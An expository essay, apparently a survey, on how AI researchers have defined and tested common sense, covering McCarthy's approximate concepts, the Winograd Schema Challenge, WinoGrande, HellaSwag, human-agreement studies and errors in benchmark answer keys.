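Lenat's test gives conflicting results for "birds can fly", because an adult might feel insulted to be told it but a children's encyclopedia might print it. The rule about presents has the same problem, since a Japanese adult doesn't need to hear it but a guidebook for tourists may include it. Under Brachman and Levesque's definition, whether knowledge counts as common sense depends on how a person learned it. Someone who grew up in Japan and a tourist will both wrap the present, but the first learned the rule from experience and the tourist from the guidebook.

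### How the term was passed on

Researchers who build datasets have mostly not chosen among these definitions. Do and colleagues looked at how papers on common sense describe it, using three ways of defining a concept from the psychologist Gregory Murphy: saying what a thing is for, listing its typical features, or giving examples. One could define a weapon as something people design or use to cause injury, or by typical features such as being sharp and made of metal.

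Five foundational or theoretical works, including Lenat's, McCarthy's and Liu and Singh's, did all three, though each gave only one or two features. The other 20 works that Do and colleagues list, many of which introduced datasets, gave no defining feature. They gave a short description, sometimes only a sentence, and cited earlier work. Nearly all of them cited Liu and Singh, many alongside papers from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle institute that produced several of the best-known datasets.

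Liu and Singh's description of one knowledge base, ConceptNet, thus became the standard reference for the whole subject. They were reporting how AI researchers already used the term, not proposing a new theory, but later researchers cited them for its meaning. ConceptNet's data probably helped to spread the definition too. CommonsenseQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, took its material from ConceptNet, so it was natural to cite the ConceptNet paper.

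With so little guidance, dataset builders filled in the details differently. The paper that introduced CommonsenseQA in 2019 included "scientific facts" in the background knowledge that people use to answer questions. The paper for a later benchmark, CIKQA, divided knowledge of the world into factual knowledge and commonsense knowledge, which seems to exclude scientific facts from common sense. Do and colleagues conclude that almost all of this work ignores the difference between commonsense knowledge and what they call referenced knowledge, which people usually get from books, school or experts.

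Their evidence is limited because a citation shows where authors sent their readers, but not what the authors had in mind when they wrote or checked questions. Do and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving a familiar word undefined is normal. But definitions can change as people pass them on, and the survey itself may contain an example. It quotes McCarthy as saying that the most important commonsense facts are about the consequences of events "the actor doesn't control". In the 1984 draft, that sentence mentions the consequences of actions first. McCarthy may have changed it by 2002, but without the actions, the sentence loses most of its connection with deciding what to do.

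### Rival definitions or parts of one ability?

The best reason to think the definitions compete is that people have to choose between them. Someone selecting questions for a benchmark must either include London or leave it out. The definitions also differ on what counts as success. A program might correctly answer any question about everyday facts but do nothing with those facts until someone asks. By Liu and Singh's definition, it would have complete commonsense knowledge, but Brachman and Levesque would call it a "fact calculator". They make this complaint about an example of Lenat's in which Cyc draws conclusions about *Romeo and Juliet* that are of no use to Cyc itself.

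Several of these researchers, however, did not think common sense consisted only of the part they emphasized. McCarthy's 1984 draft begins by distinguishing commonsense knowledge from commonsense ability. The article *Beating Common Sense*, which Liu and Singh wrote with others about practical applications, defines common sense as a great many simple facts plus "the ability to make use of that knowledge easily when appropriate". Kautz reports that Brachman and Levesque's book also separates knowledge from reasoning.

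The driver at the red light needs nearly all of the parts. An extended version of an infant's understanding of places and agents helps the driver see that the band is coming down the street and that other routes lead to the store. The driver also has to know that traffic lights can break, which most people know but few would bother to say. Americans share the knowledge that the Fourth of July is linked with parades, although it is also in encyclopedias. The driver then has to put all this together and turn the car around.

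This second view is more convincing as an account of people, because people normally have all the parts together. An adult who knows that glasses break when they fall will usually also move one away from the edge of a table. A machine can have that fact without the habit of acting on it, so people using different definitions can disagree about whether the same machine has common sense.

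## Does it matter that the term is vague?

The term "common sense" is vague because people define it in different ways and most of the definitions have unclear boundaries. Researchers also have to deal with vague everyday words such as "mountain", "heap" and "near", which a program with common sense would have to use even if everyone agreed on what common sense was. McCarthy worked out a way to handle such words, which also helps to show when the vagueness of "common sense" does harm.

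### Where a mountain ends

The best-known puzzle about vague words is the paradox of the heap, which Philosophy Now's *Should We Take Vagueness Seriously* traces to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away can't turn a heap into something else. But if you keep taking grains away and apply this rule each time, you end up calling a single grain a heap. *Rough concepts* (2019) gives the general assumption behind the rule: if a word applies to one thing, it also applies to anything that differs very little from it in the relevant respects. People accept this assumption but stop using it before the result becomes silly, while a program that only deduces would keep applying it down to the last grain.

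McCarthy (2000) argued in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* that a statement can be definitely true even if it contains a word that nobody can define exactly. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed Mount Everest in 1953, although nobody has settled which rocks and ice belong to the mountain. Bittner and Smith's work on vague names helps to explain why. Many pieces of ground could equally well count as Everest, some with more of the foothills than others, but all of them include the summit, so Hillary and Tenzing were on Everest whichever piece you choose.

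McCarthy noted that some vague concepts become clearer as people learn more. A child may barely be able to tell lemons from other yellow fruit, but lemons are a definite species that the child can learn more about. Other concepts become clearer only when people define them further. The courts keep refining what counts as taxable income, and economists have no truth to discover about it beyond what the courts have decided. McCarthy thought there was no true boundary of Everest to discover either. People could draw it in incompatible ways, and would waste their time arguing about which was closer to the truth. But there is a true answer to whether George Mallory and Andrew Irvine reached the summit in 1924, and someone may yet find it.

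### Reasoning without exact definitions

McCarthy's method is to give a program two conditions in place of a definition. One condition is enough for the word to apply, and the other is something the word can't apply without. For heaps, they would look like this:

enough(x) → heap(x)

heap(x) → needed(x)

Suppose a programmer decides that 10,000 grains piled together are enough for a heap, and that a heap needs at least ten.

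1. Shown a pile of 50,000 grains, the program concludes from the first rule that it is a heap.
2. Shown three grains, it concludes from the second rule that they are not a heap, because a heap would have at least ten.
3. Shown 200 grains, it can't prove either answer, so it leaves the question open.

If both rules are true, every conclusion the program draws from them is true, and nobody has to say exactly where heaps begin. The paradox doesn't arise, because the program has no rule about taking away one grain. The numbers 10,000 and ten are exact, but they only mark the limits of what the program can prove. A programmer who thinks they are too close together can move them further apart.

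The two conditions sometimes coincide if the program considers only a limited range of things. In McCarthy's example, an object in a particular grocery is a lemon if and only if it is a small yellow fruit. That definition fails for lemons in general, but a robot sent to that shop could use it without making a mistake.

McCarthy also considered a robot that stacks blocks. It plans as if a block is either on another or not, though a real block can sit in many positions and may hang over the edge. To check whether the robot can safely plan this way, you use the simple theory to predict the result of a move. Then you translate the move into an exact movement of the real block, work out where the block ends up, and describe that in the simple theory's terms. If the two descriptions match, the robot can ignore the exact positions. If the robot puts the block so far off center that it falls, they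 don't match, and the robot needs a more detailed theory.

McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, expected programs to use many terms that have no agreed definition, and disagreed with people who had argued that computers need exactly defined terms. In an earlier paper, he blamed "much pedantry" in science and philosophy on people demanding exact definitions where they don't belong. But he called that paper exploratory, and he had not classified the many ways concepts can be approximate. A robot would also have to notice when an approximate concept no longer works. It could treat every small yellow fruit as a lemon in a shop where that is true, but not after it left.

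### Why researchers might leave the term vague

"Common sense" could be an approximate concept like "heap". Everyone would call it common sense that a toy still exists when someone covers it with a cloth, and hardly anyone would say the same of the contents of Stanford's computer science examination. Researchers could work on the clear cases and ignore the rest.

Davis takes a similar view. In a survey of benchmarks quoted by Do and colleagues, Davis calls the boundaries between commonsense knowledge and other kinds "extremely vague" and thinks making them precise would be "wasted effort." Researchers who ignore the boundaries end up studying how programs use world knowledge in general or how they reason in general, and both are worth studying.

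Other sciences manage with vague terms. Biologists study viruses even though they disagree about whether viruses are alive, and psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on what it is. Much of the work on common sense doesn't depend on a definition either. For example, designers of a household robot have to keep it from putting the cat away on a shelf, whether they call that a problem of common sense or of safety.

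AI researchers often report scores for common sense and compare them over time, while biologists rarely have to report how much life something has. A vague term can do more harm in AI research, because someone has to decide which questions go into the test.

### What two benchmarks contained

Do and colleagues checked 100 random items each from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and CommonsenseQA 2.0, a later test of yes-or-no questions, to see what the dataset builders had included. Three postgraduate students, each with at least a year of research experience on common sense, trained for three hours and then marked whether each item required commonsense knowledge or referenced knowledge, the kind found in books. Each item received the label that most of them chose.

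The share of items that needed referenced knowledge was 0.27 ± 0.09 in CommonsenseQA and 0.56 ± 0.1 in CommonsenseQA 2.0 (95% confidence intervals). Questions in CommonsenseQA 2.0 include whether male seahorses can give birth and whether electrons are smaller than mesons. The intervals account for chance in which 100 items the researchers sampled, but not for the possibility that other annotators would classify the items differently.

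A score on CommonsenseQA 2.0 is hard to interpret because more than half of the questions are about referenced knowledge. A program that knew every such fact and tossed a coin for the other questions would score about 78%. In Do and colleagues' experiment, no model scored that high on either kind of question.

For that experiment, they labeled 300 items from each test and gave them to four models from 2023: Gemini-Pro, ChatGPT, Mixtral-8x7B and a small version of LLaMA 2. All the models except ChatGPT did about 4 to 7 points worse on the items that needed commonsense knowledge. In CommonsenseQA, for example, Gemini-Pro got 75.5% of those items right and 80.6% of the others. ChatGPT did only 1 point worse on the commonsense items in CommonsenseQA, and 2 points better on those in CommonsenseQA 2.0.

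These gaps are small given how few questions were involved. If 27% of the 300 CommonsenseQA items needed referenced knowledge, there were about 81 of them, and a gap of 5 points is about four questions. Three models showed a gap in the same direction on both tests, which is some evidence that it was real, but their results are not independent because they all answered the same questions. The experiment is better evidence about the tests than about the models, and all four models are far behind those of late 2026.

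It is also unclear how much the vague term was to blame. Do and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study why the builders included so much referenced knowledge. They also looked at 50 items each from a collection of Winograd schemas and a test about explaining everyday events, and found that nearly all needed common sense. The builders of those tests worked with the same vague term but avoided the problem by asking about particular everyday situations, which leaves little room for referenced knowledge such as facts about mesons.

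The annotators' labels are evidence against Davis's view that sharpening the boundary is wasted effort. Their agreement on CommonsenseQA was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A week later, they judged the same items on eight features. Those most useful for predicting their labels included whether people usually learn the fact from their own experience and whether it is a matter of shared belief and observation. This suggests that people with a few hours' training can find the boundary most of the time, which is enough to sort questions.

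### Measuring agreement

Whiting and Watts let ordinary people decide what was common sense. Magubane (2024), in *The Commonalities of Common Sense*, quotes Watts as saying that we all believe we have common sense, but rarely have to spell out which of our beliefs belong to it or who else shares them. In a 2024 paper, Whiting and Watts analyzed answers from 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, about 4,407 statements. Each person saw 50 statements and was asked whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

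From the answers they calculated a score called commonsensicality, which applies to both statements and people. A statement's score combines two numbers. Consensus is how far people are from an even split, and awareness is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) works through the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country."

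1. Of the 22 people who saw it, 19 agreed, which is 86%. Consensus is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5), or 0.73.
2. The majority agreed, and 21 of the 22 people had predicted this, so awareness is 0.95.
3. Commonsensicality is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 0.83.

Because the two numbers are multiplied, a statement scores well only if both are high. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14. Even if all 21 had predicted the majority correctly, the statement could not have scored more than 0.38.

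For a person, consensus is the share of statements on which they agree with the majority, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's opinion. The same formula combines the two, and the median person scored 79%.

CSSLab, Watts's research group at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest, and that people's race and politics made little difference. Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all shared the same beliefs. Most of the groups they found had either few people or few shared beliefs, so they concluded that common sense is not very common. This second result relies heavily on a statistical model, because each person rated only about 1% of the statements and the model predicted the rest of their answers.

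The result also depends on the choice of statements. Nearly two-fifths came from news reports, political campaign emails and books of aphorisms, including "A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone." Lenat would not have included that in Cyc. People would surely have agreed much more if all the statements had been like "A ball is round", which was also on the list. Asking people what they agree on avoids defining common sense, but researchers still have to choose which statements to ask about.

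### How language models scored

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions. Twenty-five models scored below the human median. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. All the models came out between October 2022 and June 2024, except GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026.

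The table shows six of the models, with scores in percent. Where Nguyen and colleagues had a figure, the last column gives the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test about elementary scientific facts and everyday situations.

| Model | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 | – |
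| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | January 2024 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 | – |

Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, scored higher on commonsensicality than GPT-5. Nguyen and colleagues also found no significant link between a model's commonsensicality and how much users preferred its answers in side-by-side comparisons, across the 24 models for which they could compare the two. Either the newer models gained almost no common sense while improving at nearly everything else, or the score measures something different from what most people want from a model.

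Some features of the test favored people. Each person's answers helped determine the majority answer, while the models' answers did not. Counting each model's vote too raised GPT-5's score only from 75.7% to 77.0%. GPT-5 also had to answer with just yes or no, under an instruction meant to discourage it from reasoning first.

### Is agreement the same as being right?

A model can lose points on commonsensicality by being right when most people are wrong. McCarthy thought common opinion was mostly correct, but that science could often correct it when it was not, and the correction might then become common sense. For example, people now take inertia for granted, but few have absorbed the law of conservation of momentum. A model that understood momentum would disagree with most people wherever their intuitions were wrong, which would lower its consensus score.

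Nguyen and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks have a similar weakness. A high score may only show that a model agrees with the person who wrote the answers, and they think this has created an "illusion of success". That is a fair criticism of questions about manners or what people probably want, where being right mostly means knowing what others expect. It is much weaker for questions about whether a dropped glass will fall, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

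Raters classed 2,805 of the 4,407 statements as opinions and 1,602 as facts, and almost all the models scored noticeably higher on the facts alone. One of the opinions, "We should vote an underdog who supports a more civil government", has no correct answer, and a sensible person could take either side. Disagreeing with the majority about it hardly shows a lack of common sense, though a person with common sense may be able to predict what the majority thinks. Awareness therefore seems a better measure than consensus for such statements. GPT-5 ranked 25th of the 35 models on consensus but 11th on awareness.

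Some researchers have begun to write programs that allow for disagreement about everyday beliefs. In *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) consider whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. A language model proposes many different sets of everyday beliefs, and a logic program works out what follows from each. If seven sets out of ten lead to bringing a gift, the answer is yes. This method did better than several others in the paper's tests. But the beliefs come from a language model, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, models were only modestly good at imitating the spread of human opinion. The best model's scores for the statements had a correlation of 0.43 with people's scores, while two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.60 with each other.

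### Progress towards what?

The vagueness matters because results from the same two models can support opposite claims about progress. GPT-4o answered 96.6% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, up from 83.8% for GPT-3.5 and above the human score of 91.7%. But on a measure of agreeing with other people and knowing what they think, GPT-4o scored 75.2%, down from GPT-3.5's 76.8%, and ranked below about two-thirds of the people it was compared with. Someone who defines common sense by the first test could say that AI has gone beyond humans, while someone who defines it by the second could say that progress has stopped.

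Someone who doesn't say which target they mean can also change it after seeing a result. A skeptic can decide that a test a system passed never required common sense, and an enthusiast can decide that a question it failed was a trick or really tested specialist knowledge. Either may be right. Researchers found that systems could pass Winograd schema tests using the statistics of text, and a model that gets a question about mesons wrong has not shown a lack of common sense. But if people can always change the target, no result can refute either "AI is gaining common sense" or "progress has stalled".

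To make a claim that evidence could refute, a person has to decide before seeing the results which tasks and what score would change their mind. It also helps to give people the same tasks, since a skeptic who keeps making the test harder may end up with one that most adults fail.

None of this requires an exact definition of common sense. People who disagree about seahorses and Japanese presents can leave them out and, following McCarthy's method, test whether a system knows that the covered toy is still there or that a dropped glass will fall. Nearly everyone's definition requires a system to handle such cases, so repeated failure would count against it. Success would be less conclusive, because some people's definitions require more. To show that progress has stalled, a critic would also need results from at least two dates, since a system can fail many questions while failing fewer each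 year.

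## Have the tests measured common sense?

The best-known test of common sense in AI is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which University of Toronto computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. Language models passed it within ten years, and its designers then concluded that it had not measured common sense.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, objected that a machine taking the test has to lie about itself and can respond with jokes and evasions instead of answers. They wanted questions that any English-speaking adult would find easy and that anyone could grade.

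They modeled the questions on Winograd's pair of sentences in which a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence. They used the term "Winograd schema" for a pair in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. The most famous is Levesque's: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase.

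The designers expected the changed word to defeat programs that relied on word statistics. A program would see only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue in the rest of the sentence, such as word order, would favor the same answer in both versions and so be right only half the time. The changed word would not help much either, because pairs like "given" and "received" appear in statistically similar contexts. Levesque and his co-authors therefore called the test "Google-proof" and thought it "wildly implausible" that a program could use statistics to decide when to switch its answer from the council to the demonstrators.

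They also threw out pairs that were too easy. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", only the women can be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. In another sentence, they replaced a racecar that zooms past a school bus with a delivery truck, because people often mention racecars and speed together. Other sentences were too ambiguous. If Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner, "he" could mean either man.

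Good schemas were hard to write with all these restrictions. Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour. The collection grew to 150 schemas, and researchers usually report scores on a standard set of 273 sentences from it.

### From guessing to 90%

The challenge ran as a contest only once, on 11 July 2016. The first round used 60 pronoun problems from published writing, which were easier to collect than schemas. In a typical problem of this kind, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. "She" must be Mrs. March, since the baby is the other woman's. According to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, the best entry got 58% right, so nobody won a prize and there was no second round. Most other entrants had given their programs the specific facts needed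 for the published examples, which did not help with new ones.

Three years later, language models came close to the human score of about 95%. The 2018 figure in the table comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the others come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a history of the challenge by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues.

| Date | Questions | Best score |
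|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | The contest's 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Published schemas | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Published schemas | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | Unpublished schemas | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | Published schemas | 90.1% |

The successful models had learned from large amounts of ordinary text, and their makers then trained them further on sentences resembling the test. Vid Kocijan, who led the team that scored 72.5%, was a graduate student at the time. In 2011 the computer scientist Ed Hovy had told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

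### The designers' verdict

Kocijan, who first came close to beating the test, wrote the history with Davis, Marcus, Morgenstern and Thomas Lukasiewicz, two of whom helped design it. They judge that people did use common sense to answer the questions, which were easy to score, but that the test was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. The designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to because people use it to do so.

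Several people had warned them, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would look for "clever tricks" to solve this one narrow problem without improving language understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now say that he was right.

A high score doesn't show that a system used tricks, so this verdict needs other evidence. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested popular language models without first training them on similar sentences, and scored them more strictly. The models did no better than chance. Kocijan and colleagues add that even when models chose the right answer, they often could not pick out the correct explanation for it. Kocijan and colleagues also acknowledge that Elazar's analysis focused on systems with special training for the task, and so did not cover later models that did well without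 such training.

In 2023 one of those later models still had trouble with the most famous example. In *Dialectical language model evaluation*, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023) asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, what "it" meant in a sentence about a trophy that wouldn't fit in a case because "it" was too small. ChatGPT wrongly chose the trophy, explaining that the trophy was the subject of the sentence. When they changed "small" to "big", ChatGPT chose the case, which was also wrong. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could not reliably reason about fitting one thing inside another, but it is little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

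### Three ways to pass without common sense

A question's wording can give away the answer. One sentence in the standard set describes a tree that crashes through a roof, and ends, "Now, I have to get it repaired." People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without understanding what happened. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. Obvious clues therefore can't account for a score of 90%, though less obvious ones might.

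The answer can also be in the training data. Writers on AI have cited the trophy sentence hundreds of times, and a language model may have learned from some of those articles. Levesque and his co-authors foresaw this and called the test Google-proof only as long as nobody posted the answers on the web. Researchers also leaked questions by reusing them. The training set of one later benchmark overlaps heavily with the standard 273 sentences, so a model trained on that set and tested on those sentences will already have seen many of the answers. Such leaks probably don't explain the 89.0% in June 2019, because the questions in that test came from an unpublished collection.

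Multiple choice makes questions easier because the right answer is always among the options. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) quote a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Without options, someone would have to imagine water falling from above without rain. The options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain, and a program can choose the waterfall just because it is the one most closely associated with water.

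### WinoGrande and HellaSwag

In 2019 researchers published two much larger tests that they hoped would be harder to pass in these ways. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) worried that scores on the existing tests exaggerated how much common sense machines had. They paid crowd workers to write roughly 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. To vary the sentences, they gave each worker a randomly chosen how-to article as inspiration, and they then used a program to filter out sentences with telltale patterns. They also used WinoGrande to train the model that scored 90.1% on the original schemas.

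*HellaSwag* (Zellers et al., 2019) tested whether models could choose the most sensible ending for a short passage. In one item, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A wrong ending in an item about driving advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds. Models scored under 60% on an earlier version of the test when it came out, but within a few months a new language model called BERT reached 86%, close to the human score of 88%. For HellaSwag, the designers therefore had a language model write the wrong endings, and kept the ones that fooled other models but looked absurd to people.

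| Test | Guessing | People | Best models at release | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50% | 94% | 59–79%, depending on the amount of training | Close to people by 2022 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | About 95% | Under 50% | About 92% (Qwen 2.5 32B, 2024) |

Neither test has much room left to show improvement, since the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the last column.

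HellaSwag's method caused a different problem. The model that wrote the wrong endings was primitive by later standards, and many of its endings are bad in ways that have nothing to do with the passage. According to one, you can improve the color of a car seat "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats." In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the passage and showed models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Without the passage, Qwen 2.5 32B still got about 70% right, and in one comparison 18% of the questions were answered correctly by all ten models.

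These results show that HellaSwag is a poor measure of commonsense reasoning, but they don't show that it measures none. Qwen got another 22% of the questions right when it was given the passage, so it was making some use of the passage. Even without the passage, rejecting an absurd ending like the advice about the red light takes some knowledge of everyday life, though rejecting the one about the vinyl seats takes only familiarity with English.

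WinoGrande did much better on the same check. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, scored 58.9% with the sentence and 49.8% without it, which is no better than guessing. WinoGrande's answer options are single words, so on their own they reveal little about which is correct. But Kocijan and colleagues find that its sentences are often flawed and do not come close to meeting Levesque's rules.

### When the answer key is wrong

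A test is also misleading if its official answers are wrong or if sensible people disagree about them. Many sections of the standard tests rely on very few judges. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reports that independent sets of answers from several people are not available for most commonsense benchmarks.

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) collected more judgments on 250 questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQa, a test about social situations. In one question, Ash has made up for failing a test by retaking it, and the model has to choose whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. People who saw one answer at a time and rated its plausibility from 1 to 5 gave "proud" an average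 of 4.8, although it was not the official answer.

The official answer failed to get the highest rating in 22.4% of the questions, but that doesn't mean those answers were wrong. When people saw all the options together and chose the best one, as the test requires, the majority agreed with the official answer more than 87% of the time. Many of the disputed questions were ambiguous, and people did worse on them too. On the disputed Social IQa questions, people agreed with the official answer 71% of the time, compared with 94% on the rest.

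Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) found more disagreement in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They took 30 questions from each of nine tests, seven of them from the commonsense category of a large collection called BIG-Bench, and gave them to 117 people. On average, a person's answer matched the official one 69.7% of the time. The figure was 88% for simple ethical questions but 45% for a test of whether remarks are supportive, where guessing would give 50%. One remark in that test was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is that this is unsupportive, but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

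Ying and colleagues deliberately chose tests of subjective matters such as morals and humor, so their average probably understates agreement on questions about trophies and suitcases. It also measures how often individuals agreed with the answer key, and an official answer that seven people in ten choose still has majority support.

Chizhov and colleagues had a language model check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public test set, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of people. The model marked 8.0% of the questions as having more than one correct answer, and 1.1% as having a better answer than the official one. Edwin Chen had earlier checked 300 HellaSwag questions and found errors in 36% of them, but that figure includes mistakes that need not affect the answer.

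Errors like these make scores near the top hard to interpret. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 10% of the questions. A system with perfect judgment would score 90%, and one that scored 97% would have to reproduce many of the mistakes. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes how this could lead to false reports of "superhuman" performance. On an ambiguous question, people taking the test give their own opinions, while a model can gain an advantage unrelated to common sense by learning from the training questions which answer the question writers usually prefer.

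### Testing machines like infants

DARPA's Machine Common Sense program, announced in 2018, tried to move away from written questions. The part of the program about what infants understand drew on methods from developmental psychology. Psychologists can't ask a baby whether a hidden toy still exists, so they show it a possible event and an impossible one, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and time how long it looks at each. If it looks longer at the impossible event, they infer that it expected something else. Researchers can show an AI system similar scenes and check whether it rates the impossible one as more surprising.

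Such a test has no wording to give the answer away, and its answer key doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Ash's feelings. But it can still contain clues. If the impossible scenes all have a sudden change in the picture, for example, a program could learn to detect those changes without knowing anything about toys.

The program's other part used existing written benchmarks. About a year into the four-year program, some teams had already met most of its goals for those benchmarks. Matt Turek, who ran the program for DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that this was mainly due to the rapid improvement of language models, and "doesn't mean that they've learned common sense." He gave no scores for the child-inspired part, and said it raised "fundamental questions" that psychologists and AI researchers still had to answer.

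### If every test falls

Machines keep passing these tests without acquiring common sense, which may mean that the tests never measured it. Kocijan and colleagues come close to this view when they write that a language model's success with the trophy sentence is "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards solving the larger problem reliably.

But machines would also pass one test after another if they were gaining common sense. If passing a test is enough to show that it was a bad test, no test could ever be evidence that a machine has common sense. Craig Boutilier, another AI researcher, raised this difficulty in 2012, when the Winograd scores were still close to chance. He asked the designers to imagine that a system had passed, and to consider whether that alone would convince them that it was intelligent. If not, they could have changed the test before any system passed it.

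A skeptic needs evidence besides a high score to dismiss a result fairly. HellaSwag provided some, because models still scored above 25%, the score expected from guessing, when its passages were deleted. The same check on WinoGrande gave the opposite result. On the Winograd schemas, models did badly under stricter scoring and could not explain their choices. That is a good reason to doubt the models of 2019, but not every later model that gets the same questions right.

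Morgenstern told Communications of the ACM that text statistics reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists", which seems about right. A model that uses those statistics to connect roofs with repairs has learned something true about the world, but the test can't show whether the model could use that knowledge for anything besides resolving pronouns.

### What a better test would need

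A better test would need new questions each time, so that no model could have seen the answers. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a hundred questions are enough to distinguish a system that guesses from one that does as well as people. At Davis's rate of three an hour, one expert could write a hundred schemas in only about a week. Distinguishing a score of 90% from one of 95% would take more questions.

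The designers should also give the questions to many people beforehand and drop those they disagree about. For matters of opinion, where disagreement is normal, Ying and colleagues would instead compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. Running a model on the answer options alone would have exposed most of HellaSwag's faults before publication.

Guessing and shallow clues help much less if a system has to get every version of a question right. *CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) scored systems this way on six practical tasks, including translation and judging whether advice is safe. One item has a headline about melting glaciers in China that threaten the water supply. The system should accept that the writer means to show the effects of climate change, and reject a version in which "effects" becomes "causes". The best of 13 systems scored about 18%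 lower than people when each version was scored separately, and about 37% lower when a mistake on any version lost the whole item.

Free answers and follow-up questions reveal more than multiple choice, as they did when Cohn and Hernández-Orallo asked ChatGPT to defend its answer about the trophy. The designers of the Winograd challenge considered asking for explanations but decided against it because they had no clear way to grade them. Grading is now less of an obstacle. Leelawat and Griffin adapted a detective board game in which players read the evidence bit by bit and write answers in their own words instead of picking from a list. They built an automatic grader and checked it against human graders. Over nine months of 2025, AI models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. Solving mysteries takes more than common sense, but the game requires broad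 everyday knowledge.

A test should also check whether a system can use the same knowledge in different tasks. A person who knows that a large object won't fit in a small container can use this to understand the trophy sentence, follow a video of someone packing, or plan how to load a van. Kocijan and colleagues note that a model trained to resolve pronouns may be able to use such knowledge only for that task. Someone could write new questions about containers for all of these tasks and get skeptics and enthusiasts to agree on a passing score before any machine took the test.

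## Why do Davis, Marcus and others say progress has been slow?

In their 2015 review, Davis and Marcus called progress on commonsense reasoning "frustratingly slow", though they did not claim that it had stopped. They listed four areas, such as reasoning about time, where researchers had done well, but hardly any of this work had reached the programs people used. Those programs mostly relied on word statistics, which worked until a sentence became slightly complicated. In June 2015 Google Translate correctly translated "The electrician is working" into German, using the verb for doing a job. When given "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working", it produced a German sentence that meant the electrician was in good working order.

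Davis, Marcus and others gave five reasons why a better program was hard to build and one reason why few people tried. Most of these reasons depend on somebody having to write the knowledge down. Language models have removed some but not all of these obstacles.

### Subjects without a theory

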